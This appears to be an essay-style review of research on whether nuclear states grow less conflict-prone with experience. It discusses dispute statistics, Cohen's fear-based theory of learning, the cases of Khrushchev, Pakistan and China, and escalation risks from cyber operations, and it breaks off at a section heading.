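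*Proliferation & Instability*, an undergraduate thesis (Sagerstrom 2019), tested the prediction that tension between an established nuclear power and a new one rises until the newcomer's first nuclear test and then falls. The regressions gave this little support, while the case studies gave it more. American officials considered a strike on China's nuclear programme before its first test, but within ten years of the test the two countries had their most stable relationship in decades. A student's regressions can't settle much, but the contrast is typical of research on this subject, where the most compelling cases often don't reflect a general statistical pattern.

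### Ten states and a handful of rivalries

Only nine states had acquired nuclear weapons by 2001, and North Korea became the tenth in 2006. Rivalries between nuclear states are also scarce. In *No paradox here?*, Bailo and Goldsmith (2021) scored the conflict between every pair of states from 1954 to 2010 by the hostility and severity of their disputes. Both states had nuclear weapons in 1,115 of the roughly 566,000 pair-years, or about one in 500. These pair-years came from 44 pairs, 25 of which had no conflict at all.

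| Pair | Years in the data with both nuclear | Average conflict score | Approximate share of all conflict between nuclear states |
|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 21 | 3.54 | 27% |
| United States–Soviet Union/Russia | 57 | 1.00 | 20% |
| United States–China | 47 | 1.09 | 18% |
| Soviet Union/Russia–China | 47 | 0.80 | 13% |
| United States–Pakistan | 21 | 0.93 | 7% |
| The other 39 pairs | 922 | 0.04 | 14% |

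India and Pakistan account for over a quarter of the conflict but less than 2 per cent of the pair-years. Without them, the average score for nuclear pairs would fall from 0.25 to about 0.19.

A small sample doesn't bias a result in a predictable direction, but it can make the peculiarities of one or two states look like a general pattern. South Africa gave up its weapons after about a decade, so it appears only in the record of inexperienced nuclear states. By 2001, only the United States, the Soviet Union and its successor Russia, Britain and France had owned nuclear weapons for more than forty years, and three of those four were allies. A comparison of old and new nuclear states is therefore partly a comparison of NATO members with India, Pakistan and apartheid South Africa. Comparing each state only with its own past removes fixed differences between states. A statistical check in the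 Good Authority post did this and found about half a dispute fewer per year with nuclear weapons, at a significance level of roughly 0.10. The post gave this result little weight, and the check didn't separate a state's early nuclear years from its later ones.

Small samples can produce absurd estimates as well as uncertain ones. *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* rejects an earlier finding that two nuclear states are some 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war with each other. If an ordinary pair of states went to war once in 5,000 years, a nuclear pair would do so once in 13.5 billion years. Statistical models can generate such figures when one category contains almost no wars, because the data then do not keep the estimated risk from approaching zero. Using more suitable methods, the study finds that pairs of nuclear states are not significantly less likely to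 fight wars, and not significantly more or less belligerent in conflicts short of war.

With so few cases, a finding of "not significantly" establishes little. The Kargil War of 1999 between India and Pakistan killed more than 1,000 people. If it was the only war in the 1,115 pair-years, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate of war would run from about one in 44,000 pair-years to one in 200, even if every year were independent of the others. The record would look much the same whether nuclear weapons prevented nearly all wars or hardly any.

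Adding more pairs of states doesn't solve the problem. Bailo and Goldsmith object that most studies compare nuclear rivals with every other pair in the world, including pairs like Tanzania and Turkey that had nothing to fight about. Including such pairs makes non-nuclear states look peaceful, which exaggerates how much conflict nuclear weapons cause. It also makes the estimates look more precise than they are. The objection applies less strongly to Horowitz, who studied how states respond to challenges and so left out pairs that never have any.

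Bailo and Goldsmith instead use a method called synthetic control. For each pair of nuclear states, they construct an artificial pair from a weighted mix of other pairs, chosen to resemble the real pair's record before it went nuclear. They then check whether the real pair has more conflict afterward than the artificial one. They had enough data for India and Pakistan, China and India, and North Korea and the United States. Only one of the three fits the expectation that nuclear weapons increase conventional conflict between their owners. This is a better comparison than Tanzania and Turkey, but it tests what happens after states acquire nuclear weapons, and Bailo and Goldsmith leave open whether relations between rivals eventually become calmer.

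### What Kargil can and can't show

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and in 1999 its troops crossed the line dividing Kashmir, starting the Kargil conflict. This looks like a new nuclear state behaving recklessly, but scholars disagree even about why India held back. S. Paul Kapur quotes the Indian army chief, who said that the country's leaders avoided crossing the line themselves because they wanted international support. Sumit Ganguly thinks world opinion could not have restrained a government facing an election and an angry public, and infers that India feared Pakistan's arsenal. He admits that no incontrovertible public statement supports this inference. Bailo and Goldsmith doubt that the available evidence can decide between the two explanations.

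Kargil also has an explanation that doesn't involve inexperience. In a 2015 model by the political scientist Robert Powell, the risk of nuclear war stops India from using its full conventional strength. That lets Pakistan start a small conflict that the threat of Indian retaliation would otherwise have deterred. A weaker state can then make the outcome depend on resolve rather than military strength. If Powell is right, Pakistan may have understood its new weapon fairly well. It would also have the same incentive after fifty years with the weapon, as long as India stayed stronger and Pakistan still cared enough about Kashmir. A lasting decline in Pakistani challenges under those conditions would support learning from experience over Powell's explanation.

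### Who builds a bomb, and who gets challenged

States that build nuclear weapons tend to have dangerous rivals already. Gartzke and Jo point out that this makes the bomb look like a cause of conflicts that were part of the reason for building it. To deal with this, they used an instrument, a variable that affects whether a state builds nuclear weapons but has no other effect on its disputes. They estimated the bomb's effect using only the part of the decision that the instrument explains, which excludes the part that comes from existing quarrels. This works only if the instrument has no other connection with conflict, which researchers can argue for but never fully prove.

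Existing quarrels would exaggerate the early rise in reciprocation that Horowitz found, and they could also produce the later reversal. If governments tend to finish their bombs when a rivalry is at its worst, most rivalries would cool in the following decades, and reciprocation would fall even if nobody had learned anything. An instrumental variable for nuclear possession doesn't remove this problem, because the quarrel can fade while the owner gains experience.

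Deterrence also distorts the record by changing which challenges occur. If a new bomb deters the less committed challengers, the remaining ones care a great deal about the issue and probably threaten something the target also cares about. The target will then respond to a larger share of challenges even if it is no more willing to escalate than before, which would also exaggerate the effect of acquisition. This could explain the reversal only with an extra step, such as opponents gradually realising that nobody will use a nuclear weapon over fishing rights and returning to minor provocations.

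Sanaei (2021), in *A Double-Edged Sword*, criticises earlier studies for largely ignoring this kind of selection. He analyses which states receive challenges separately from which states reciprocate them. His main variable is nuclear risk, meaning the chance that someone will use a state's nuclear weapons in a conflict without authorisation from its political leaders. No one can observe this risk directly, so he estimates it in two ways, with a simple index of characteristics that should raise it and with a statistical technique that infers it. With both estimates, states with riskier arsenals receive fewer challenges but are also less likely to reciprocate when challenged.

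The reasoning behind the second result is easy to show. Let ρ be the chance that a conflict turns nuclear, w the value to the nuclear state of fighting a conventional war, and C the cost of a nuclear one. If the challenger stands firm, reciprocating is worth:

(1 − ρ)w − ρC

Suppose that conceding is worth 0, w is 0.2 and C is 100. If the nuclear risk is one in 1,000, reciprocating is worth about 0.1, so the state should reciprocate. If the risk is three in 1,000, reciprocating is worth about −0.1, so the state should concede.

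Sanaei's finding poses a problem for the strong form of the claim. New nuclear states often have untried procedures and poor control over their weapons, so by his reasoning they should answer fewer challenges, whereas Horowitz finds that they answer more. But Sanaei's model assumes that leaders know how risky their own arsenal is, and new owners may not. If the true risk is three in 1,000 and an inexperienced leader believes it is one in 1,000, he will answer a challenge that he should let pass. The two results would then be consistent, and the harm would come from leaders underestimating the weapon's dangers. But this is a guess about what leaders believe, and neither study's measure of reciprocation can confirm it.

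### Arsenals that grow with experience

A state usually has more nuclear weapons, and better ways of delivering them, in its thirtieth year of possession than in its first. France tested a bomb in 1960 but had no stockpile until 1964, while the Soviet Union had 40,723 warheads in 1986. These figures come from *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, a 2015 draft by Kroenig and Trager on how the balance between two nuclear arsenals affects disputes. A researcher who counts only years of possession may therefore mistake the effects of changes in the arsenal for the effects of learning.

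The direction of the error depends on how a larger arsenal affects a state's behavior. If RAND's analysts are right that a state with a small, vulnerable force feels pressure to use it or lose it, that pressure should ease as the arsenal grows, and the reversal Horowitz found would exaggerate the effect of learning.

Kroenig and Trager argue for the opposite effect. In their model, a state that could destroy its rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike would be tempted to do so during a conventional war. The rival, knowing this, would be tempted to fire first. Both can foresee this, so neither starts a conventional war. Once both can retaliate, they have less to fear from a first strike, and a conventional war becomes a more reasonable risk. This is the stability-instability paradox, the idea that making nuclear war less likely makes smaller conflicts more likely.

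Their test covers pairs of nuclear states between 1950 and 1992. They count a pair as stable if each state could deliver nuclear weapons to the other's homeland, either with submarine-launched missiles or with other missiles or bombers whose range exceeded the distance between the capitals. Moving from an unstable to a stable position is associated with a 950 per cent increase in the probability of a militarized dispute, but the sample contains only 46 disputes, so the exact size of the effect is very uncertain.

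If the direction is right, growing arsenals would have hidden some of the calming effect of experience, and Horowitz would have underestimated the reversal. But a pair of nuclear states usually takes some years to reach mutual vulnerability, so the same result also counts against the expectation that disputes between nuclear rivals disappear over time. Neither result can simply correct the other, because Kroenig and Trager measure whether a dispute happens, while Horowitz measures whether a state responds to one.

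China might help to separate the effect of experience from that of arsenal size, because it kept a fairly small nuclear force for decades after its first test in 1964. Its rate of disputes fell after it got the bomb, which suggests that a state can come to have fewer disputes without a huge arsenal. But Mao died in 1976, and by then China had already begun to mend its relations with the United States. Either change could also explain the decline, so even this case doesn't isolate the effect of experience.

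### Years as a measure of experience

How long a state has had nuclear weapons depends on the starting date, which is sometimes a matter of judgement. Bailo and Goldsmith treat Pakistan as a nuclear power from 1990, eight years before its tests. The Kargil War therefore came nine years after acquisition by their date, but one year after if counted from the tests. Bailo and Goldsmith's figures imply a starting date of 1988 for India, which exploded its first device in 1974. France counts as a nuclear power in 1962 if the starting date is its first test, although it had no weapon it could deliver.

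Random errors in dating when a state acquired nuclear weapons would normally make the effect of experience look smaller than it is, because they mix inexperienced states with experienced ones. The errors may not be random, though. Governments choose when to test, and a researcher who counts from a test held during a period of tension will tend to find that the first years were tense. Researchers can check for this by trying several starting dates, but that would not solve the deeper problem that two states can have nuclear weapons for the same number of years and face very different crises.

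### The end of the Cold War

In 1990 the United States had owned nuclear weapons for 45 years, the Soviet Union for 41, Britain for 38, France for 30 and China for 26. All five were new to the weapons during the tense decades after 1945, and by the time they had long experience with them, the Soviet Union was collapsing. Much of the decline in conflict among them may reflect the end of the Cold War rivalry. If so, the record exaggerates the calming effect of experience, possibly by a great deal.

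India, Pakistan and North Korea provide a partial check because, by Bailo and Goldsmith's dates, all three were new nuclear powers around or after the end of the Cold War. If the period alone explained the calm among other nuclear powers, these three should have been calm too. India and Pakistan were not calm with each other, but they had already fought three wars before either had a nuclear arsenal.

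Researchers can also compare states within the same year, which removes the effect of any change that affects all of them equally. The statistical check in the Good Authority post did this, and the lower rate of disputes among nuclear states remained. But the end of the Cold War affected Washington and Moscow far more than it affected Brazil, and correcting for worldwide trends doesn't remove that difference. Kroenig and Trager's data end in 1992, which avoids most of this problem but leaves out nearly all of the nuclear rivalry between India and Pakistan.

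### Fighting through others

Even if reciprocation really did decline, nuclear states might not have become less aggressive. In 2026, Atwell and Logan extended the existing datasets to record how direct each conflict was as well as how intense. They found that two nuclear-armed states are significantly more likely to engage in indirect conflict. The Soviet Union armed North Vietnam against the United States, and the United States armed the Afghan rebels against the Soviet Union, but a list of direct disputes between the two superpowers might include neither war.

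If nuclear states turn to proxies as they gain experience, the fall in reciprocation partly reflects a shift to indirect conflict. Atwell and Logan compared pairs of states with and without nuclear weapons, so their finding doesn't establish that indirect conflict grows with years of possession. Testing that would require comparing how often new and old nuclear rivals fight indirectly, including in wars like those in Vietnam and Afghanistan.

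## How leaders learn restraint, and when they do not

If nuclear states do have fewer disputes over time, one possible reason is nuclear learning, a change in a state's or leader's beliefs and practices that comes from experience with nuclear weapons. In *Fear and Learning in Tehran*, the political scientist Michael Cohen argues that ambitious leaders of new nuclear states hold back only after they have come close enough to nuclear war to be afraid of it. His main cases are Nikita Khrushchev, Mao Zedong and Pervez Musharraf.

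### From confidence to fear

Suppose a leader wants to change something about his region and now has nuclear weapons that can reach his rival. He has little experience of making nuclear threats, so he judges by whatever examples come most easily to mind, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. According to a review by NIICE, a Nepalese research institute, Cohen's book *When Proliferation Causes Peace* argues that this habit leads him to an assertive foreign policy. If his first threats seem to work, or at least do him no harm, he makes more. He issues an ultimatum, seizes some land or arms an insurgency. His rival resists, both sides mobilise, and the leader comes to believe that nuclear war may be hours or days away. He backs down, and afterwards he avoids any policy that he thinks could bring him to the same point again.

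In Cohen's account, neither ordinary respect for nuclear weapons nor reading about somebody else's crisis is enough to teach a leader restraint. The leader must also believe that he has some control over whether war breaks out. Cohen relies on laboratory experiments in which people took fewer risks after seeing frightening images, such as snakes or the September 11 attacks. Fear had little effect on people who thought they could do nothing about its source. He therefore warns the United States against deliberately frightening a new nuclear state, because a leader who expects a foreign army to overthrow him whatever he does may see no reason to hold back.

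The experiments measure choices people make soon after looking at a picture, while the theory requires an effect that lasts for years in a head of government. Cohen thinks the effect should be much stronger in leaders, because their fear is real. That is plausible, but no laboratory experiment could test it, so support for the theory has to come from the historical cases.

The strong form of the claim about inexperience has only limited support. New owners of a weapon are more dangerous, but only until their first serious scare. Cohen's *Fear and loathing* examines how far nuclear weapons emboldened Khrushchev and Mao, and concludes that the danger was real but substantially smaller than people usually assume.

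### Khrushchev from Berlin to Cuba

The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear bomb in 1949, but Cohen counts its inexperience from 1959, when it could first reliably hit the United States with nuclear missiles. By the usual measure of years since the first test, the Soviet Union had been a nuclear power for thirteen years at the time of the Cuban Missile Crisis, but by Cohen's measure Khrushchev was in his fourth year with such missiles.

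Khrushchev's first lesson in nuclear threats was misleading. In November 1956, after Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal, he bluffed by hinting at rocket attacks on Britain and France. Britain and France stopped soon afterwards, mainly because Washington put financial pressure on London. But Khrushchev's son Sergei recalled his father learning that "the mere mention of nuclear-armed missiles had a powerful effect".

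On 27 November 1958 Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to leave West Berlin, then let the deadline pass. He renewed the demand in June 1961 at a summit in Vienna with the new American president, John F. Kennedy. East Germany began building the Berlin Wall in August. Khrushchev withdrew his deadline in October, and ten days later American and Soviet tanks faced each other at a crossing point in the city. According to Cohen, Khrushchev never feared an imminent nuclear war during these two crises. In May 1962 he decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba.

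The first Berlin ultimatum doesn't fit Cohen's dates well, because it came before the missiles from which he starts counting. It fits the psychological explanation better, because Khrushchev already believed that talking about missiles worked, and he acted on that belief before he had much to back up the talk.

Kennedy revealed the Soviet missiles in Cuba and announced a naval blockade on 22 October 1962. Within days, Khrushchev told the Presidium, the top Soviet leadership, that "we started out and then got afraid" and that a clash might become a big war. On 28 October he agreed to remove the missiles. Two days later he told the president of Czechoslovakia that the two sides had been on the verge of war, and in December he told the American editor Norman Cousins that of course he had been scared.

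The Presidium remarks are the best of this evidence, because Khrushchev made them in private while the outcome was still open. By the time he spoke to the Czechoslovak president, he had to explain a retreat to an ally, and saying "we were nearly at war" helped justify it. When he spoke to Cousins, he had an interest in presenting the retreat as wise.

Khrushchev's policy did change. According to Cohen, he made no attempt to send the missiles back, tolerated the Western presence in Berlin, made concessions in the stalled talks on a nuclear test ban and accepted milder communist revolutions in Iraq and Laos. Cohen argues that stronger American defences can't explain this, because Kennedy could not have stopped him from issuing another ultimatum over Berlin.

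Fear probably did affect Khrushchev after the Cuban crisis, but he may also have had other reasons not to issue a new ultimatum over Berlin. A year before the crisis, the Wall had stopped the flight of East Germans to the West, which was the most urgent part of his Berlin problem. It hadn't ended his interest in the city, since he told the Americans in 1962 that he meant to raise Berlin again after their November elections. In return for removing the missiles from Cuba, he also got Kennedy's promise not to invade the island and a secret agreement to take American missiles out of Turkey.

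Not everyone in Moscow drew the same lesson from the Cuban missile crisis. Vasily Kuznetsov, a senior Soviet diplomat, warned an American official afterward that the United States would never be able to do this to the Soviet Union again. Khrushchev's successors apparently concluded that the mistake had been to start a confrontation from a weak position, and they built a missile force as large as the American one.

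### Pakistan from Kargil to 2002

Cohen dates Pakistan's nuclear weapons to about 1990. Deaths in the Kashmir insurgency, which Pakistan supported, rose from 30 in 1988 to nearly 2,000 in 1992 and more than 4,500 in 2001. Musharraf, then army chief, helped plan the 1999 Kargil operation, in which Pakistani troops secretly occupied mountain positions on the Indian side of Kashmir. India discovered the troops in May and fought to retake the heights. On 4 July Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, agreed in Washington to withdraw.

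Sharif may have been the one who was frightened. Bruce Riedel, an aide to President Bill Clinton who was at their Washington meeting, later wrote that Clinton asked Sharif whether he knew his army was preparing nuclear missiles, and that Sharif seemed taken aback. Musharraf's memoir dismisses the story, saying Pakistan's nuclear capability was not yet operational in 1999. If that is true, the bomb can't have given the Kargil operation much protection, though Musharraf had reasons to deny that he brought his country near nuclear war. He overthrew Sharif in October 1999, so anything Sharif had learned in Washington no longer guided the government.

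On 13 December 2001 gunmen attacked the Indian parliament. India blamed groups based in Pakistan and moved hundreds of thousands of troops to the border, and Pakistan mobilised too. In January Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, promised not to let anyone use Pakistani territory for terrorism. In May gunmen killed about 30 people at an army camp near Jammu, many of them soldiers' relatives. India's prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, threatened to invade. Pakistan tested three missiles, and Musharraf threatened to respond to an invasion with nuclear weapons.

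According to Cohen, by the end of that month Musharraf "hardly slept" and feared imminent nuclear war. In a speech on 27 May he told Pakistanis that they were at a crossroads of history, and on 1 June he urged both governments to avoid any miscalculation. He later opened secret talks with India that may have come close to a settlement on Kashmir.

Cohen also finds that Pakistan's English-language press gave the crisis about eight times as much coverage in the last week of May as in December 2001, and nearly as much as it had given the Kargil War at its height. This is weak evidence about Musharraf's state of mind, because newspapers report dramatic events and would have covered an invasion threat however he felt about it.

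Some of Musharraf's statements suggest that he learned other lessons. On 17 June 2002 he said that Pakistan had been compelled the month before to show that it did not bluff, which sounds as if he thought his threats had worked. A year later he told the *Washington Post* that there would certainly be no war, but he credited the three wars the countries had fought, rather than the crisis, for their knowledge of the hazards. Cohen responds that Musharraf made no such statements after Kargil or the attack on parliament, so something in May 2002 must have prompted them.

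American pressure is the obvious alternative explanation. After September 2001 the United States wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, and in June 2002 an American envoy obtained Musharraf's promise to permanently stop militants from crossing into Indian Kashmir. Cohen admits that Musharraf's fear and the American pressure came at the same time and that their effects are hard to separate. He doubts that the pressure achieved much, because Pakistan handed no militants to India and later released many of those it had arrested. But this objection also applies to his own theory, since a president frightened enough to abandon nuclear coercion had good reason to lock up the people who might start the next crisis.

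### Other reasons for the calm

Chance could explain some of the calm after a crisis. Suppose the roll of a die decided how tense a rivalry was each year. The year after a six would be calmer five times out of six, so a historian who begins with the worst crisis will nearly always find that things improved. Luck would produce six years without another six about a third of the time, but thirty years without one less than 0.5 per cent of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show why the Soviet case is stronger evidence of learned restraint than the Pakistani one. Moscow made no second attempt like Cuba in the three decades before the Soviet Union collapsed, while Musharraf stayed in power for six years after 2002.

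Joseph Nye, in a 1987 article on American and Soviet nuclear learning, gave fear a smaller role. He distinguished simple learning, in which a government changes its methods, from complex learning, in which it changes its goals. He argued that officials and experts on both sides gradually came to share knowledge of what nuclear weapons would do, how easily control over them could fail and why their spread to other states was dangerous. They built this knowledge into procedures and agreements, such as the hotline of 1963. The learning was uneven, and the two sides agreed much less about what forces deterrence required. In the Cuban case, Khrushchev's acceptance of West Berlin looks like complex learning, because he gave up a goal, while his successors' missile build-up looks like simple learning.

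Scott Sagan is more pessimistic about what armed forces learn. *The Limits of Safety* (1993) describes why military organisations often fail to learn from near-disasters. The causes are ambiguous, people shape their accounts to avoid blame, junior staff don't report their mistakes, and secrecy keeps one unit from hearing about another's. On 28 October 1962, the day Khrushchev backed down, operators at a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile launched from Cuba. A test tape simulating such an attack had been running just as a satellite came into view. In November 1979, after American forces had gained seventeen more years of experience, exercise data got into their warning system again, and screens showed a large Soviet attack. Fear of war can make a president more cautious, but it would not have prevented this kind of error.

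Cohen replies that military routines have not yet caused a nuclear war, and that they were most dangerous when political leaders were trying to change the status quo. If he is right, restraint by political leaders makes military accidents less likely to escalate, but not less frequent.

S. Paul Kapur expects Pakistan's aggression to last. In *Dangerous Deterrent* (2007), he argues that nuclear weapons give a dissatisfied and militarily weaker state two reasons to act aggressively. The weapons protect it from all-out retaliation, as in Powell's model, and they draw in outside powers who may force the stronger side to negotiate. Both reasons remain after a frightening crisis. Kapur attributes Pakistan's quieter behavior after 2002 to particular circumstances, including American pressure and the militants who had turned on the Pakistani state. These militants tried twice to kill Musharraf in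 December 2003. India also finished a fence along much of the dividing line in Kashmir in 2004, which made infiltration harder.

Later events support Kapur's view more than Cohen's, but not decisively. In November 2008 gunmen from the Pakistan-based group Lashkar-e-Taiba killed more than 160 people in Mumbai, and further attacks led to Indian air strikes in 2019 and to the fighting of May 2025. Pakistan denies ordering any of the attacks. None of them resembled Kargil, where Pakistan's army itself had crossed the Line of Control.

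Part of the disagreement comes from treating behaviour as a single scale from reckless to restrained. Mark Bell's 2015 article *Beyond Emboldenment* lists six ways nuclear weapons can change foreign policy. A state may become more aggressive in existing disputes, expand its goals, act more independently of its allies, do more to strengthen them, stand firmer when challenged, or compromise more readily. Britain, Bell's main case, stood firmer, depended less on Washington and did more for its junior allies, none of which amounts to starting conflicts.

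Cohen's cases differ more when sorted by Bell's list. Kargil was aggression, while placing missiles in Cuba was partly aggression and partly an effort to protect an ally. In 1969 Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River, after the Soviets had patrolled it more aggressively and wounded several Chinese soldiers. Cohen thinks the bomb made China respond more forcefully, which is mostly standing firm on Bell's list. Responses like that would raise a state's rate of reciprocation even if it had never started a dispute.

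### Leaders who served but never fought

Leaders also bring experience into office. *How Prior Military Experience Influences the Future Militarized Behavior of Leaders* (Horowitz and Stam, 2014) uses the backgrounds of more than 2,500 heads of state between 1875 and 2004 to examine which kinds of leader were most likely to start militarized disputes and wars. Former rebels and people who had served in the armed forces without seeing combat were the most likely to do so.

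In a draft of the article, Horowitz and Stam (2012) explain that service without combat might matter because military life makes people comfortable with the idea of using force, but only combat shows them the risks. Their examples of leaders who served without seeing combat are Kaiser Wilhelm II and George W. Bush. A post on the Cambridge University Press blog points out that most rebellions fail, so a rebel who ends up in power is probably a risk-taker whose biggest gamble succeeded.

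In general, leaders with combat experience were not especially warlike. But in states that were extremely autocratic or had weak civilian control of the military, they were more likely to use force. Musharraf, who had fought against India in 1965 and served in the war of 1971, fits this exception well.

Countries in dangerous regions might choose soldiers as leaders, and would have got into fights anyway. Horowitz and Stam's results held when they adjusted for this. The results also held when they looked separately at leaders who had come to power in ways as close to random as possible, and when they took into account estimates of how likely each leader was to have a military background.

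The finding may also apply to new weapons, because an army that has trained with a weapon but never fought with it resembles an officer who served without seeing combat. If the comparison holds, a little experience with a weapon could be worse than none, and years of successful exercises could make a government bolder without making it more careful.

But Horowitz and Stam measured leaders' general military experience, usually gained in youth, rather than their experience with particular weapons. A former infantryman who saw heavy fighting has no special knowledge of nuclear missiles or targeting software. They also studied decisions to start disputes, whereas the claim about inexperience is mostly about letting them escalate. And because they recorded only each leader's background before he took office, they can't detect what he learned afterwards.

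Khrushchev's experience of war did not always restrain him. In a letter to Kennedy on 26 October 1962, which Horowitz and Stam quote, he wrote that he had taken part in two wars and knew that war "ends when it has rolled through cities and villages". He already knew this when he issued the Berlin ultimatum in 1958.

Close contact with violence doesn't always make people cautious. Horowitz and Stam cite a survey of retired American officers in which those who had been in combat were less sensitive to risk than those who hadn't. They also cite research in Burundi which found that people from villages exposed to fighting took more risks and cared less about the future. Cohen could answer that his theory doesn't predict caution in these villagers, because people in a civil war have no control over the source of their fear, but the officers are harder for him to explain.

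### When the frightened leader leaves

Cohen expects a leader's successors to show similar restraint, because they will probably have been afraid in the same crisis. He also holds that leaders cannot learn this restraint by reading history. If both claims are right, nuclear learning lasts about one political generation.

Leonid Brezhnev, who replaced Khrushchev in 1964, had been in the Soviet leadership during the Cuban crisis and did not try anything similar. But in October 1973 he threatened to send Soviet troops to the Middle East unilaterally, and the United States raised the alert level of its forces in response, so restraint had limits even among leaders who remembered the Cuban crisis.

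Pakistan's case is less encouraging. Ashfaq Parvez Kayani, the army chief during the Mumbai attack, had been director of military operations during the 2001–02 crisis. It is still unsettled whether the high command approved the attack. If it did, an officer who had lived through the earlier crisis took a similar risk. If not, the militants the state had supported for years did not share its leaders' restraint.

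Russia's formative nuclear crisis, over Cuba in October 1962, is more distant, and Vladimir Putin turned ten that month. When he made nuclear threats during the war in Ukraine, Russia had possessed nuclear weapons for more than seventy years. NIICE cites those threats, and North Korea's behaviour towards its neighbours, as reasons why people still ask whether proliferation can bring peace. The threats are surprising if states retain the experience that teaches restraint, but less so if only individual leaders do. However, Putin seems to have aimed them mainly at keeping NATO out of the war, and Cohen thinks frightened leaders settle for using nuclear weapons as a deterrent.

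China and Russia provide the best evidence that restraint can outlast the leaders who learned it. After the fighting of 1969, they agreed on measures to prevent conflict, and China has not used force against Soviet or Russian positions since. The two countries settled the last of their border dispute in the 2000s, under leaders who had not been in charge during the crisis. The settlement left no disputed island to fight over, so later Chinese leaders' restraint did not depend on remembering the fear.

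The rival accounts lead to different expectations about new leaders and about states that never have a nuclear crisis.

| Source of restraint | When a new leader takes over | If no crisis ever happens |
|---|---|---|
| Fear in a crisis | Restraint lasts while people who lived through the crisis are in charge | An ambitious leader keeps pressing |
| Shared knowledge and institutions | Restraint lasts if the officials, procedures and agreements do | Restraint can still develop |
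| Military organisations that learn badly | The same faults continue | The faults stay hidden |
| Lasting incentives | Nothing changes until the dispute or the balance of forces does | The weaker state keeps challenging |

The risk of nuclear war could be much higher if each new leader has to learn restraint afresh. Suppose that learning takes one dangerous crisis, and that each such crisis has a 2 per cent chance of ending in nuclear war. A state that learns once and never forgets runs a total risk of 2 per cent. If each of ten successive leaders has to learn from his own crisis, the total risk is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent.

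### Before the first crisis

On Cohen's account, the dangerous period has no fixed length. The Soviet Union took about three years to go from its first usable missiles to the Cuban crisis, China took five years from its first test to the war scare of 1969, and Pakistan took about twelve to reach the crisis of May 2002. So a first decade without a crisis doesn't show that a country has learned caution, because it may not have tested its rival hard enough yet.

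Learning restraint through a crisis is also dangerous. In October 1969, as a plane carrying Soviet negotiators approached Beijing, Chinese leaders feared that the visit was cover for a surprise attack. Mao had already sent senior officials out of the capital. China put its missile forces on their highest alert, ready to launch immediately, and Cohen reports that its forces stayed on full alert for another six months. The fear may have made China more careful for decades, but in those weeks it made it easier for a war to start by accident.

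Cohen's three crises all ended without a nuclear war, but that is weak evidence that they were safe. If each had carried a 20 per cent risk of nuclear war, there would still have been about a 50 per cent chance of all three ending peacefully. If one had ended in nuclear war, nobody would now cite it as an example of learning.

A weapon can also be new to both sides, as military AI is to the United States and China. If a faulty assessment by software helped to cause a crisis, the leaders might never find out, and would probably blame each other. They might then learn to be careful about the dispute but continue to trust the software. A leader who thinks that automated systems are moving faster than he can follow may also feel that he can't control the outcome, and by Cohen's reasoning, fear would then do little to restrain him.

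Nye's account is more hopeful because it holds that governments can build shared knowledge without first coming close to war. But to do so they need evidence that both sides accept. American and Soviet scientists could agree on what a hydrogen bomb would do to a city because both had exploded hydrogen bombs and measured the results. Rivals that keep their best systems secret have no comparable measurements in common.

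## New weapons without agreed thresholds: cyber operations and drones

Two governments can agree on what a weapon does and still disagree about what its use means. In the 1960s the economist Thomas Schelling asked how enemies keep a war limited when they can hardly talk and have little reason to believe what they hear. He thought they settle on lines that stand out to both sides, such as a river, a border or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons. In the Korean War, American bombers mostly stayed out of China and Chinese aircraft did not attack American bases in Japan, although no agreement required this restraint.

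Thresholds work better when they separate kinds of action rather than amounts. In Schelling's example of poison gas, two armies can agree on "no gas" without communicating, but "some gas" would leave them guessing how much, where and against whom. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, quotes Schelling's remark that thresholds "distinguish new activity from more of the same activity".

The threshold for a new weapon could plausibly be drawn in several places. If a cyber attack blacked out a city, the government could treat it as a computer intrusion, which governments routinely tolerate, or as the equivalent of bombing a power station. It might care mainly about whether anyone died, or whether the power station also supplied a missile base. Farrell and Glaser (2018), writing about American cyber doctrine, warn that states may see one form of retaliation as more escalatory than another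 even if both do the same damage. If the attacker judges the blackout by the means used and the victim judges it by the effects, they will disagree about whether the attack crossed a threshold.

Rivals usually rely on precedent to judge how the other side classifies the use of a weapon. Each time one side uses it and the other responds mildly or forcefully, both learn something about the other's view. A new weapon has few precedents, so they have to guess.

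### How a mild signal becomes a grave one

States often can't tell whether an intruder in their networks is spying, preparing for later use, sending a warning or about to attack, according to an article on the defence site War on the Rocks. During a crisis, an intelligence agency might break into the network through which a rival commands its nuclear forces, just to find out whether the rival is preparing to launch. The agency's own leaders might consider the operation prudent. But if the rival's technicians found the code, they couldn't work out the intruder's purpose from it, because access that lets him read messages may also let him block them.

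The rival's leaders therefore have to consider the worst the code could do. If they think they are about to lose control of their missiles, they may disperse them, put them on alert or fire first. The spying government knows it wasn't planning an attack, so it sees their response as an unprovoked move towards nuclear war.

*Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, an essay by the nuclear policy scholar James Acton, lists this mistake among several ways a state could wrongly conclude that its nuclear deterrent was under attack. Another is that malware meant for ordinary military systems accidentally spreads to nuclear ones. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), on the risks in a crisis between the United States and China, notes that a state might also correctly detect preparations for a severe cyber attack and use force first to prevent it.

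An example with invented numbers shows why the timing matters. Suppose the rival will act only if it thinks the chance of an imminent attack is at least one in five. In quiet years it has found a hundred intrusions and none led to an attack, so it puts the chance at about one in a hundred and sends a diplomatic protest. If it finds the same code, placed for the same purpose, during a crisis with troops moving on the border, it puts the chance at one in four and acts.

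Governments have much experience with peacetime cyber intrusions, but it may mislead them in a crisis. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* points out that nobody has yet seen cyber operations used in a militarized crisis between two nuclear-armed peers. It advises policymakers to temper any hope that such operations would help calm one.

### Do people judge an attack by its means or its effects?

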